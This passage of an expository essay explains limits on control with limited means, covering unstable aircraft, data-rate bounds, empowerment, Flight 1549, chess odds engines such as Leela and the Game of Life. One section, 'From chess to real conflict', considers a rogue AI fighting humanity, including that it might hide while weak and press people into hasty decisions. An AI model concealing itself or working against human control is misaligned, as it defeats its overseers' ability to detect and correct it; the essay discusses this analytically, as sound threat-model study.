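where Ωₐ is the available bandwidth and Ω₁ is the frequency up to which the aircraft must perform well. For the X-29, with a = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 radians per second, the peak is about 1.7. That left too little safety margin for the usual military standard. Several design teams had argued for years over why none of them could meet it, and the aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement.

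The available bandwidth depends partly on design. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, re-examined the X-29 for NASA using detailed models of the aircraft and its controls. Stein had attributed the figure of 40 radians per second mainly to the flexing of the airframe and the speed of the computer. Grauer found that it came mostly from the actuators and the control law together. In one model, the actuators and basic controls gave a bandwidth of about 25. Sensors and filters reduced it to 16, and an extra element in the control law, which partly anticipates the aircraft's motion, raised it to 40. But the integral in Bode's rule was 9.5872 in all three versions.

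So better design made the aircraft considerably safer to fly without changing the total that Bode's rule fixes. Grauer also found that Stein's shortcut is too imprecise for setting safety margins, and that it gave misleading estimates for the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft. The X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its airframe starts to flex at about half the frequency, so it was not much easier to control.

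### How many bits a second

A controller needs information as well as force, and the data-rate theorem gives the minimum. Suppose that the controller knows the aircraft's position to within a 10-centimetre interval. With a = 2 per second, any uncertainty doubles in ln 2/2, or 0.35 seconds. The interval is then 20 centimetres wide, and one bit, saying which half the aircraft is in, reduces it to 10 again. The controller needs one such bit every 0.35 seconds, or

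a/ln 2 = 2/0.693 ≈ 2.9 bits per second.

If information arrives at any lower rate, the controller's uncertainty grows without limit and it cannot keep the aircraft near the target. Measuring more often does not change the required rate, because less new uncertainty builds up between measurements. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem limits how much a given amount of information can improve on blind action, while this theorem gives the rate at which information must arrive.

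*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) states the general form for systems that advance in steps. The minimum data rate is the sum of the logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues, which are the factors by which the system's unstable motions grow at each step. According to *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014), the discovery of this threshold led researchers to extend it to random disturbances, nonlinear systems and channels that several controllers share.

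*Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) notes that disturbances and slow communication never lower the minimum. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that if the channel is noisy, each unstable motion also needs its own reliable stream of messages. A correct reading that arrives too late is of little use because the error has grown in the meantime.

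Even the X-29's growth rate of 6 per second requires only about 9 bits per second, far less than a telephone call. In practice a controller needs much more, since the minimum keeps errors from growing forever but doesn't make them small. Still, an aircraft with good sensors is much more likely to run short of force or time than of bits. The standard theorem also assumes an actuator that can make any correction. The aircraft in the example cannot return to its target from 0.6 metres away, even if its controller receives a billion bits per second.

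### Variety and empowerment

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed measuring a controller's means differently, by counting its possible responses. Under his law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces, or, in his words, "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose that an aircraft may meet any of 12 disturbances, that its controller has three responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so three responses can produce it for at most three. The 12 disturbances must therefore lead to at least four outcomes, however well the controller chooses. To get the same outcome every time, the controller would need 12 responses.

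The law depends on that second assumption, because an actuator that forces every state into the same place, like the one that set either side of a coin to 0, needs only one response. The law also concerns the number of responses, not their strength. A control stick with a million positions between −1 and 1 has far more variety than a two-position switch, but neither can recover the aircraft from 0.6 metres.

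Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed a measure in 2005 that counts effects instead of responses. They called it empowerment. It treats the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the messages sent and its later sensor readings as the messages received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel,

E = max I(A;S),

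where A is a sequence of actions, S is the sensor reading afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. In a world without chance, this is simply the logarithm of the number of different readings that the agent can bring about.

For example, a robot in the middle of an open floor divided into squares might be able to stay put or move one square in any of four directions. Five outcomes are possible, so its empowerment over one step is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In a corner, only three outcomes are possible, so its empowerment is 1.6 bits. If it is walled in on all sides, its empowerment is zero. Having more actions does not increase empowerment if they all have the same effect, and neither does having a strong effect that the robot's sensors cannot detect.

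Empowerment roughly measures the size of the reachable set, but not whether that set contains the goal. A controller that starts on target can put the aircraft anywhere within 3.2 metres of it after one second. If its sensor can distinguish positions 10 centimetres apart, the controller can produce about 64 different readings, which is 6 bits of empowerment. A controller that starts 0.6 metres from the target, beyond the recovery bound, also has 6 bits. It can put the aircraft anywhere from 1.2 to 7.6 metres away, but it can no longer return it to the target. Its empowerment falls only when the aircraft crashes and every action leads to the same result. High empowerment is therefore good evidence that an agent can affect what happens, but weaker evidence that it can achieve its goal.

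### Flight 1549

An aircraft can also have working controls but too little energy. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of Canada geese at about 860 metres, about a minute and a half after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all thrust. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, and the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, could still steer, but the only energy left to keep the aircraft in the air came from its height and speed.

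The aircraft climbed for another 19 seconds, trading speed for height, and reached about 930 metres at 95 metres per second. Engineers add the two kinds of energy together as an energy height,

h + v²/(2g),

where h is height, v is speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is how high the aircraft would be if it could convert all its speed into height. For Flight 1549 it was about 1,390 metres. With a mass of around 68 tonnes, the aircraft had some 930 million joules of usable energy, about as much as 22 kilograms of jet fuel releases when it burns. Its tanks held tonnes of fuel, but the damaged engines could no longer turn it into thrust.

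Good piloting could determine how the aircraft used this energy but could not add to it. Forty seconds later, the aircraft was down to about 500 metres and flying at 108 metres per second, which gave it an energy height of 1,095 metres. It was losing about 7 metres of energy height every second. At that rate, it would lose about 260 metres of energy height if the pilot took 35 seconds to decide what to do, and turning back would also be harder if the aircraft was still flying away from the runway.

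The US National Transportation Safety Board tested whether the crew could have returned to an airport. Its 2010 report describes 15 usable simulator runs in which pilots turned towards a runway as soon as they lost thrust. Eight of the runs ended in a successful landing.

| Runway | Runs with an immediate turn | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | 6 | 2 |
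| Teterboro 19 | 2 | 1 |

The board also had a pilot wait 35 seconds before turning towards LaGuardia's runway 13, to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise the problem and decide what to do. That attempt failed. One delayed run is not enough to establish exactly when the runway went out of reach, but even when the simulator pilots turned immediately, knowing what was about to happen, they failed to land in nearly half of the attempts. A perfect controller that needed no time to decide might well have reached runway 13, but the real crew would have risked the lives of people in a densely built city as well as those on board by trying.

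Sullenberger chose the Hudson River, which was still within reach, and came down on it about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. He flew the final approach more slowly than he intended, which contributed to a hard impact and damage to the fuselage, but all 155 people on board survived. The board concluded that ditching had given them the best chance, and credited the crew's decisions and the cabin crew's evacuation. It also credited two things the pilots had not arranged. The aircraft carried slides that doubled as life rafts, which this route did not require, and rescuers were close by.

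## Chess with missing pieces: how much skill makes up for lost material

An aircraft that has drifted beyond its recovery bound cannot return, because the instability consistently pushes it further away. Human opponents, however, make mistakes that an agent with limited resources can exploit. Chess shows how much this can help, because strong players have long given weaker ones a head start by removing some of their own pieces, which is called giving odds. At queen odds, for example, the stronger player starts without a queen.

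By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points besides the king. Skill has its own scale, the Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when the player loses. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

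A rating lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. An international master is typically rated about 2,400, a grandmaster at least 2,500, and the best human just over 2,800. The strongest chess programs, known as engines, are rated around 3,600. These ratings use the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. Ratings on Lichess, the free website where most of the games below took place, tend to be higher.

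The formula also works backwards, turning a set of results into a performance rating. If an engine that starts without a rook has a performance rating of 2,400, a human rated 2,400 should score 50% against it.

### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested in 2023 how large a material advantage an amateur needs to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. With a rating of about 1,100, titotal had roughly a one in 1.3 million chance of winning an ordinary game. Stockfish played at the highest level Lichess offers, with a second to calculate each move.

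| Stockfish starts without | Points, titotal to Stockfish | Games | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A queen | 39 to 30 | 10 | 90% |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | 4 | 50% |
| A rook | 39 to 34 | about 50 | about 2% |
| A knight | 39 to 36 | a few | 0% |

The samples are small, especially for the two bishops, but the difference between a queen and a rook is too large to be luck. titotal's method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. Once all the knights and bishops are traded, a lead of 39 to 30 becomes 27 to 18, which is proportionally larger, and the engine has fewer pieces to set traps with.

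The extra rook helped much less than its nominal value of five points. A rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, so titotal in effect played the opening against Stockfish with equal material. By the time the rook could join in, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead. Flight 1549 similarly had fuel in its tanks that it could not use after its engines failed.

Using a material advantage also takes skill. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who found that he could start without a knight against students rated about 600 points below him and break even. He estimated that a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points for players near international master level, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. When titotal was a child, titotal's father, a much stronger player, often won their games without a queen.

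titotal's target was a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had likened humanity fighting a highly capable AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in working out the details because the amateur simply cannot expect to win. titotal replied that the amateur can win with an extra queen. If people discovered a rogue AI early, they might have a similar advantage in resources, and at some level of imbalance no amount of intelligence would be enough. titotal did not claim to know what would count as a queen in such a conflict.

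### Playing against a fallible opponent

titotal had measured how well Stockfish gives odds, which turned out to be a poor guide to how well an engine can. Stockfish looks for the move that leaves it best off if the opponent finds the best reply. This works well from an equal position. Without a queen, every move loses against the best replies, and Stockfish chooses among them by how badly they lose, not by how hard the win is for a person to find.

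Suppose that an engine has a 5 per cent chance of saving the game after a quiet move. It could set a trap instead. If the opponent sees the trap, the engine's chance falls to 3 per cent, but if the opponent falls into it, the chance rises to 50. An engine that assumes the best reply compares 3 with 5 and plays the quiet move. Against someone who falls into such traps one time in five, setting the trap gives a chance of

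0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 50% = 12.4%.

The trap is the better choice against anyone who falls into it more than about 4 per cent of the time. How good a move is therefore depends on the opponent. Stockfish's moves were close to the best possible against a perfect player but may have been far from the best against titotal.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a free, volunteer-built engine about as strong as Stockfish. Its developers added a setting called contempt, which uses the rating difference between the players to adjust the engine's estimates of its chances of winning, drawing and losing (Leela Chess Zero, *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*, 2023). Against a weaker player, the engine then rates complicated positions more highly. The developers' first bot for knight odds used assumed ratings of 3,300 for Leela and 2,800 for the human (Leela Chess Zero, *Play with knight odds against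 Lc0 on lichess*, 2023).

Leela's play also deteriorated quickly as more pieces were missing, and contempt did not fix this, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). Leela evaluates positions with a neural network, which had been trained on games that started with all the pieces. Missing bishops were a particular problem, because the network evaluated some positions as though the bishops were still there and did not account for the resulting pawn weaknesses.

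The developers therefore trained networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the first, which learned from games that Leela played without a knight against an engine imitating strong humans. Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that later networks used 100,000 to 500,000 games each. Kolby Mcgowan, another developer, adds in the same discussion that the two sides never swapped colours in these games. The network could therefore learn how to play with missing pieces as one colour and what humans tend to overlook as the other.

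The search itself was still a problem. Leela explores continuations one position at a time and spends more time on moves that have turned out well so far, for both sides. The longer it searches, the better the replies it finds for its opponent. A trap that looks promising after a few hundred positions looks useless after several thousand, because by then the search has found the opponent's way out, even if a human never would.

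*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) removed this effect by fixing how the search picks the opponent's moves. At each position where the opponent is to move, the search runs normally for a small number of visits, then keeps choosing moves in the same proportions. For example, if the first ten visits try a tempting but wrong capture seven times and the correct reply three times, later visits choose the capture seven times in ten, even after deeper search shows that it loses. The engine can then search its own moves more deeply without assuming that the human also thinks more deeply. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

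| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Calculating 25 times as much made the engine worse with ordinary search, but much better with a better model of the opponent. The better model was worth about 150 rating points against humans online. Its drawback is that moves that work against a weak opponent may be objectively bad. Mcgowan says that a later version splits its search between ordinary and frozen replies to prevent most of the resulting blunders, but that if it searches long enough, it still finds the replies that defeat its own tricks.

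### Results against masters and grandmasters

In March 2024, Leela lost 7–3 to the grandmaster David Navara in rapid and blitz games at knight odds, using an ordinary network. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* recounts that it later beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, 9.5–4.5 with a network trained for odds. Marcogio9 reports that Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial match against a third grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman, who had 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds a move. The best earlier result against grandmasters under similar conditions was Komodo Dragon's, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches.

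Slower games were harder for Leela. In January 2025 it played Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster rated 2,473, who had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Leela moved almost instantly because of a cap on its search. Benjamin won 4.5–3.5. VnExpress notes that he won the first two games from closed positions with symmetrical pawns, which engines have long played poorly.

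Search-contempt arrived the following month. On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a club in Jerusalem to play Leela online, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move and prize money to encourage serious play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that 31 of the games were at rook odds. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2,166, which gives a performance rating of 2,321. It played up to 12 games at once on one home computer, moving at blitz speed. The humans may also have been stronger than their ratings, since 12 of the 17 who received a rook were aged 12 to 23.

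Blitz gives the human only a few minutes for the whole game. Playing at rook odds (starting without a rook) against grandmasters in the world's top 50, Leela won 39 blitz games, drew 11 and lost 9, a performance rating of 2,909. Most of these games allowed three minutes plus two seconds a move. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura drew a match at queen odds at an even faster speed, then lost in blitz by 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds.

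Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge from March 2026, in which Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela played without a queen, and the human without a queenside knight. Over the first 300 games, at three minutes each, Leela scored more than 86 per cent against strong players, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won 20–14. Kaufman then opened a similar challenge with both of Leela's knights missing, and predicted that winning it would again take a player at about Xiong's level.

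The table gives approximate FIDE ratings at which a human should break even with Leela, from the project's estimates and results.

| Leela's handicap | Human's time per game | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 2,600 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 2,400 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 2,000 |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 2,600 |
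| Queen | Blitz | nearly 2,400 |

The figure for two knights is the least certain, because Leela played only five such games in Jerusalem, mostly against juniors, and did worse in them than the estimate implies. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online games at many other handicaps, suggests that people stop or move to a harder setting once they start winning, and play too fast because Leela does. Its results therefore probably overstate Leela's strength, which is one reason to give the Jerusalem games more weight.

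In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) argued that the blitz results prove little because people make silly errors at that speed. Kaufman replied in the same discussion that Leela's performance ratings would be several hundred points lower in long games, but that its wins come partly from gradually outplaying people. He conceded that at full queen odds, a human usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose. The Jerusalem result shows that an extra rook can be too small an advantage even when the human has hours to think, at least for most players below international master level.

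titotal's figure of 90 per cent therefore says little about what a player rated 1,100 could achieve against the best odds engine. Such a player would be more than a thousand points short of breaking even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. The general claim, that some handicap is too much for any level of skill, survives. What changed in two years was how large that handicap has to be. The rules and the pieces stayed the same, so anyone who had treated Stockfish's results in 2023 as the limit of what skill could do would have set it far too low.

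### Exploiting errors and overcoming a lost position

Chess involves no chance and no hidden information, so every position has a definite result under perfect play, either a win for one side or a draw. Nobody has proved that a player who starts without a queen is in a lost position, but no strong player doubts it. If they are right, the opponent has a strategy that wins against every possible reply, and even a perfect engine would lose to it. Leela can therefore avoid losing a game it starts without a queen only if its human opponent makes at least one error that gives up the win.

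Suppose that there are n moves in a game at which the human could make such an error, and that the chance of making it is p each time, independently of the others. Then the engine's chance of avoiding defeat is at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the opponent's chance of an error on each move, is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one error is 33 per cent over 40 moves and 51 per cent over 70. If p is 5 per cent, the chance is 87 per cent over 40 moves. If p is zero, the chance is zero however long the game lasts. Real errors are not independent, because a player who is short of time or under attack tends to make several, but the formula still shows how a skilled engine can make an error more likely. It can increase n, the number of moves, by prolonging the game, and increase p by making the position confusing.

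In the queen-for-knight challenge, humans needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela, which often steered towards closed positions where they could see no way to win without giving material back. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela when it started without a rook unless their accuracy was at least 97 per cent, on a measure that compares each move with Stockfish's choice, and some people lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela usually reduced its deficit gradually as its opponents made many small errors, until one serious mistake made the game close.

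Time matters so much because it changes p for the human but hardly affects an engine that moves in a second or two. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, estimated the knight-odds bot's Lichess rating at about 2,800 in rapid games and 3,000 in blitz. In games of about a minute, the bot had won 178, drawn 2 and lost none. The later rook-odds results suggest that humans play about 600 points better in long games than in blitz, more than the usual estimate of 500.

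People can also reduce both n and p by simplifying. Players writing on Lichess recommend open, simple positions, a safe king and as many exchanges as possible. This works because an engine needs pieces to set problems, and without its bishops and knights Leela has only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns. In a comment on the analysis of Leela's games, a person who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess described beating it at these odds after about nine attempts. Once Leela was down to a couple of pieces, this player could check that each of its few possible moves was harmless.

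A side with only a king cannot win, even against an opponent who moves at random, because a lone king can never give checkmate. So a poorly equipped agent's goal may be reachable whatever the opponent does, reachable only if the opponent errs, or unreachable even then. Leela's wins all belong to the second case, since it could not force them but had enough pieces left to exploit mistakes. The second case does not exist for an aircraft beyond its recovery bound, because it has no opponent who might make a mistake.

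### From chess to real conflict

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends playing Leela to anyone who assumes that structural advantages usually beat intelligence in a conflict. Playing Leela does make that assumption harder to hold, but a real conflict would differ from chess in ways that could help either side. The break-even ratings also cannot be converted into numbers of soldiers or data centres.

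titotal acknowledged several differences that favour the more intelligent side. Both chess players see the whole board, whereas a real opponent can hide its forces and intentions. A chess player cannot win over the other side's pieces or invent a new kind of piece. The only way to gain material is to promote a pawn, so odds games say a lot about reach with given means and very little about acquisition. One commenter on titotal's essay objected that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak. People might then never get to use their extra queen, because by the time the conflict became visible they would have lost it. How likely that is depends on how well they can detect such an AI, which is partly a contest of skill too.

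Other features of chess protect the weaker side. The largest possible lead is 39 points to none, while a state facing a single rogue system might have thousands of times its resources. A chess player normally moves only one piece per turn, however many they have, whereas an army can act in many places at once. The rules also forbid unplugging the opponent's computer, but people could cut off an AI that still depended on them for electricity and servers. titotal observes that such an AI would also find it hard to use its intelligence to stop a missile approaching the server farm at 800 km/h.

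Leela also had practice that an AI in a real conflict might not get. Its developers could replay the same starting position hundreds of thousands of times against networks that imitate human players, and adjust the engine whenever people found a way to beat it. An AI in a real conflict could learn a great deal about human behaviour from existing records, but those records contain few examples of people defending themselves against an AI, and it might get only one attempt.

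The rules of chess fix how much time each player has, but in a real conflict either side could try to change the time available. An AI that could force people to respond within seconds would gain an advantage like Leela's in blitz. People who could halt the AI's operations while they worked out what to do would gain more than they do from 90 minutes at a chessboard. They could also get help from another AI. The organisers of the odds games had to guard against players secretly consulting an engine, because someone with an extra rook and Stockfish's advice would almost never lose. No rule would forbid such help in a real conflict, and titotal suggests that people working with a less intelligent but controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent one. They would first need good reason to trust their own AI's advice, as chess players already have with Stockfish.

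## Control of a large region in the Game of Life

The Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a simulated world with very simple laws. A well-designed pattern in it can build machines, computers and copies of itself without using up any material, whereas chess players have almost no way to gain material. The Game of Life can therefore be used to study, as chess cannot, how far a small agent can extend its reach when its only limits are the laws of its world and the debris around it.

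The world is a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every step all the cells update together, according to how many of their eight neighbours are on.

- A cell that is on stays on if two or three neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off.
- A cell that is off switches on if exactly three neighbours are on, and otherwise stays off.

The Game of Life is deterministic once the starting pattern is set. Some small patterns, such as a two-by-two block of cells, never change. A glider, which has five cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Gliders can carry signals, and hobbyists have used them to make logic gates and complete computers.

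### Flint's control question

Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, imagines a grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. A designer chooses the starting state of a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ square in the top-left corner. Every other cell is set at random, and the designer must choose without seeing those cells. The goal is to make the whole grid look like a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps. Flint asks whether any design can achieve this, given that the designer controls only one cell in 10²⁰.

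A glider crosses the grid from corner to corner in about 4 × 10³⁰ steps, a small fraction of the time available. But a machine that dealt with the cells one after another would have only one step for each, so a successful design needs a great many machines working at once.

No design can succeed every time. One reader, Richard Kennaway, pointed out that chance might place the same design, turned upside down, in the opposite corner of an otherwise empty grid. The grid would then stay symmetrical for ever, and because a smiley face lacks that symmetry, the design could never produce one. Charlie Steiner raised the more general problem that another part of the grid might contain an equally capable pattern built to produce a frowning face, in which case they could not both succeed. In response, Flint amended the question so that a design has to work in at least 99 per cent of random surroundings,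 though elsewhere in the discussion he was willing to accept 1 per cent.

Rivals are rare enough for the amendment to work, because nobody expects an intelligent agent to fit into a pattern small enough to turn up by chance. Oscar Cunningham, another reader, estimated how large such a pattern can be. A particular pattern of n cells appears at any one position with probability 1/2ⁿ, so a random grid of A cells probably contains it only if n is less than log₂ A. For a grid of 10⁶⁰ cells, the limit is 199 cells, or a square of about 14 by 14. (Cunningham's own answer was 20 by 20, because he took 10⁶⁰ as the length of a side.)

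An appendix to *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* describes two further limits. First, some patterns can never arise from an earlier state, so the question requires only a close likeness. Second, the corner has 10⁴⁰ cells, which allows at most 2 to the power 10⁴⁰ designs, far fewer than the number of possible final grids. For any given surroundings, almost all final grids are unreachable because the designer has too few options, as in Ashby's law of requisite variety. This limit does not rule out a smiley face, because a short description is enough to specify one.

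Flint suspects that the way to control a large region is to build an AI inside the grid, with sensors, a model of its surroundings and a way to act on them. His "AI hypothesis" is that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself must work by perception, cognition and action. To exclude cases like exploding stars, he counts only patterns that could have produced any simple shape the designer chose.

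### Building in empty space

If the rest of the grid were empty, a universal constructor would make the problem much easier. This is a machine that can build anything within a very large class of patterns if it has the right instructions. The mathematician John von Neumann designed one in the 1940s, before Life existed, for a grid world with 29 possible states per cell instead of two.

The machine has three parts and a tape. The constructor builds whatever the tape describes, the copier duplicates the tape, and the controller runs each in turn, then attaches the new tape to the new machine. If the tape describes these three parts, the machine produces a working copy of itself. The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would require an endless series of nested descriptions.

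In *A Prototype Programmable Universal Constructor for Conway's Life*, Chapman (2004) announced a constructor he had built with Dave Greene. It stored its program as a row of small stationary objects, with boats for 1 and blocks for 0, and needed 850 steps to read each one. The demonstration program turned a block into an eater, a small pattern that absorbs gliders. Patterns that build complete copies of themselves came later, and *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life* lists Gemini among the first.

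*Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains that, since November 2022, hobbyists have been able to make any constructible pattern from 15 gliders, with no debris left over. The gliders have 75 live cells in total, and the enormous distances between them encode the instructions by determining when each one arrives. In empty space, a designer can therefore make a huge range of patterns by arranging a few live cells correctly.

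### Clearing the ash

Flint's grid contains random cells that change for a while and then mostly settle into what hobbyists call ash, a scattering of small objects that stand still, blink or glide away. According to LifeWiki's *Soup*, about one cell in 35 is still on by then.

Even such thin debris is dangerous to a machine in Life. Flint notes that a computer there would stop working if almost any one of its live cells switched off. A glider that hits ash can set off a burst of activity that sends out more gliders, some of them back towards the machine that fired the first one. Eaters offer only partial protection, because each kind absorbs gliders only from certain directions. One commenter in *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* believed that nobody had built an impermeable wall, and that building one was probably impossible.

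Sensing an obstacle before acting on it is also hard. People see an obstacle by light that hardly disturbs it, but a pattern in Life has to send something into the obstacle and wait for what comes back. Cunningham warned that a probe that hits something unexpected makes more chaos to clear up. No signal can give warning of an approaching glider, because nothing crosses empty space faster. Flint replied that signals in human brains also travel much more slowly than light. People cope because they are so much larger than the photons that hit them, and he thinks machines in Life might likewise have to be far larger than the ones hobbyists usually build.

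Cunningham tried to clear ash with the obvious tool, a stream of gliders, fired slowly along twenty adjacent lanes. The collisions made more debris than they destroyed, and a column of ash grew back towards the source. A second commenter on Flint's essay had tried much the same thing with the same result.

Firing gliders one behind another along a single lane works better. In *Life inside the game of life*, a discussion on a Life forum, a hobbyist called itaibn reported trying this on a long strip of ash. With a glider every 200 steps, it took about 20 gliders to lengthen the path by one cell, and some runs cleared 10,000 cells. Gliders sent every 100 steps or faster seemed to fail. Stray eaters blocked some paths, far more often than itaibn had first estimated. Alternating between two neighbouring lanes seemed at first to widen the path, but itaibn wrote in a January 2015 correction that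 further tests had shown otherwise. A path one glider wide can carry a signal but is too narrow to build anything in.

Another contributor to the same discussion pointed out that clearing need not be foolproof if the machine reproduces. If each attempt either leaves two working machines or destroys the original, the number of machines grows on average as long as fewer than half of the attempts fail. The contributor imagined a machine that tests every spot on its building site by setting off a small reaction there, which sends back a glider only if the spot is empty. If the glider doesn't return, the machine goes back to clearing and then tests the whole site again. The contributor doubted this would work because the tests might add more ash than they removed.

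In October 2021, Greene commented on Flint's essay that recent experiments had made a workable clearing mechanism much more likely, although it was still unproven and would never be completely reliable. He thought a very slow machine might draw the face in more than 99 per cent of cases, which would satisfy Flint's stricter standard. The search continued in the summer of 2026, when *Construction Challenges and Ideas* mentioned a hobbyist who had found a new reaction while looking for groups of spaceships (faster relatives of the glider) that clear ash. So the problem was probably still open, or at least the existing methods needed improvement.

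### How much the pattern itself would have to think

If someone finds a clearing method, it may not support Flint's hypothesis. Commenting on Flint's essay, itaibn argued that random ash is statistically the same everywhere, so a routine that clears one part should clear the rest. Inventing the routine might take great intelligence, but the designer could then write it into the starting pattern, which would only have to carry it out. Another reader, Gurkenglas, sketched such a routine. The pattern would wall itself in, let the chaos settle, repeatedly stir up the ash with gliders to simplify it, and then dismantle the few kinds of object that remained. Gurkenglas compared this to the scripted opponents in a computer game.

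Flint answered that matter is also spread fairly evenly through our universe, yet a small device that rearranged the cosmos would seem to need something like an AI. He asked which feature of our physics makes the difference, if a simple routine is enough in Life. In reply, itaibn said that our universe is uniform only on the largest scales. On smaller scales it contains stars, planets and raindrops, and intelligence is valuable because it can deal with such variety. This seems right, if incomplete, because a fixed routine is prepared only for what its designer foresaw.

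Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, pointed out that the designer in Flint's puzzle knows both the rules and the statistics of the surroundings, whereas an AI could work out the rules for itself. Another reader, Richard Ngo, asked where trees and bacteria fit in. Flint agreed that they also start small and spread, and said he had almost called his idea "the life hypothesis". Ngo objected that such a broad use of "AI" would cause confusion. Bacteria also fail Flint's own test, since nobody can instruct them to arrange a continent into a chosen shape. However, a universal constructor with a fixed program could pass it in empty space.

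The other half of itaibn's objection matters more for an agent that lacks means. If the laws of Life allow no reaction that reliably clears ash, then no pattern can reliably clear it, however intelligent the pattern is.

### Reversible laws and the need for fuel

Disorder is much easier to remove in Life than in the real world, because many different grids can lead to the same next grid, so differences between starting states disappear over time. A random cell carries one bit of uncertainty, but once only one cell in 35 is on, the average is at most 0.19 bits per cell. More than four-fifths of the disorder is therefore gone before the designer's pattern has done anything. Life also has no conservation of energy. A "glider gun" emits gliders for ever without consuming anything, and Flint remarked that patterns in Life can act without collecting resources first.

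As far as anyone knows, our physical laws are reversible at the smallest scale. Two different states of the world never become the same state, so a complete description of the present would determine the past. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, concluded in a comment on Flint's essay that the control task would be impossible on average under such laws, and could succeed only if the surroundings had some helpful property, such as being mostly empty. He also noted that energy, mass and momentum are conserved, and suggested studying the question in a simple world with these features.

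Cunningham proposed Critters, a grid world with reversible rules. Critters divides the grid into two-by-two blocks, which shift diagonally by one cell at each step. A block with exactly two live cells stays unchanged. In every other block all four cells flip, and a block that had three live cells also rotates 180 degrees. No two of the 16 possible block states lead to the same state, so the whole history can be run backwards. The number of live cells after each step equals the number of dead cells before it, so the count returns to the same value every two steps and behaves rather like a fixed supply of energy.

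Flint's task fails in Critters because the possible surroundings far outnumber the acceptable final grids. Let N be the number of cells, 10⁶⁰. The designer controls so few of them that there are nearly 2ᴺ possible random surroundings, and for any one design, each leads to a different final grid. If a good likeness may have up to 1 per cent of its cells wrong, only about 2^(0.08N) grids qualify. The design therefore succeeds in at most about one case in 2^(0.92N), which is a negligible chance. This holds for every design, including one that contains a perfect reasoner.

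If only 1 per cent of the surrounding cells are live at the start, there are only about 2^(0.08N) typical surroundings, and counting alone no longer rules out success. Empty space is then a resource because it can absorb disorder. In a reply to Christiano, a reader named Ben described the resulting trade-off, in which an agent must scramble one part of the world that was in a known state to bring another part into a known state. The agent can usually use a given region as a resource or put it in order, but not both. For example, on a grid with one random half and one empty half, a pattern could at best order the random half by disordering the empty one.

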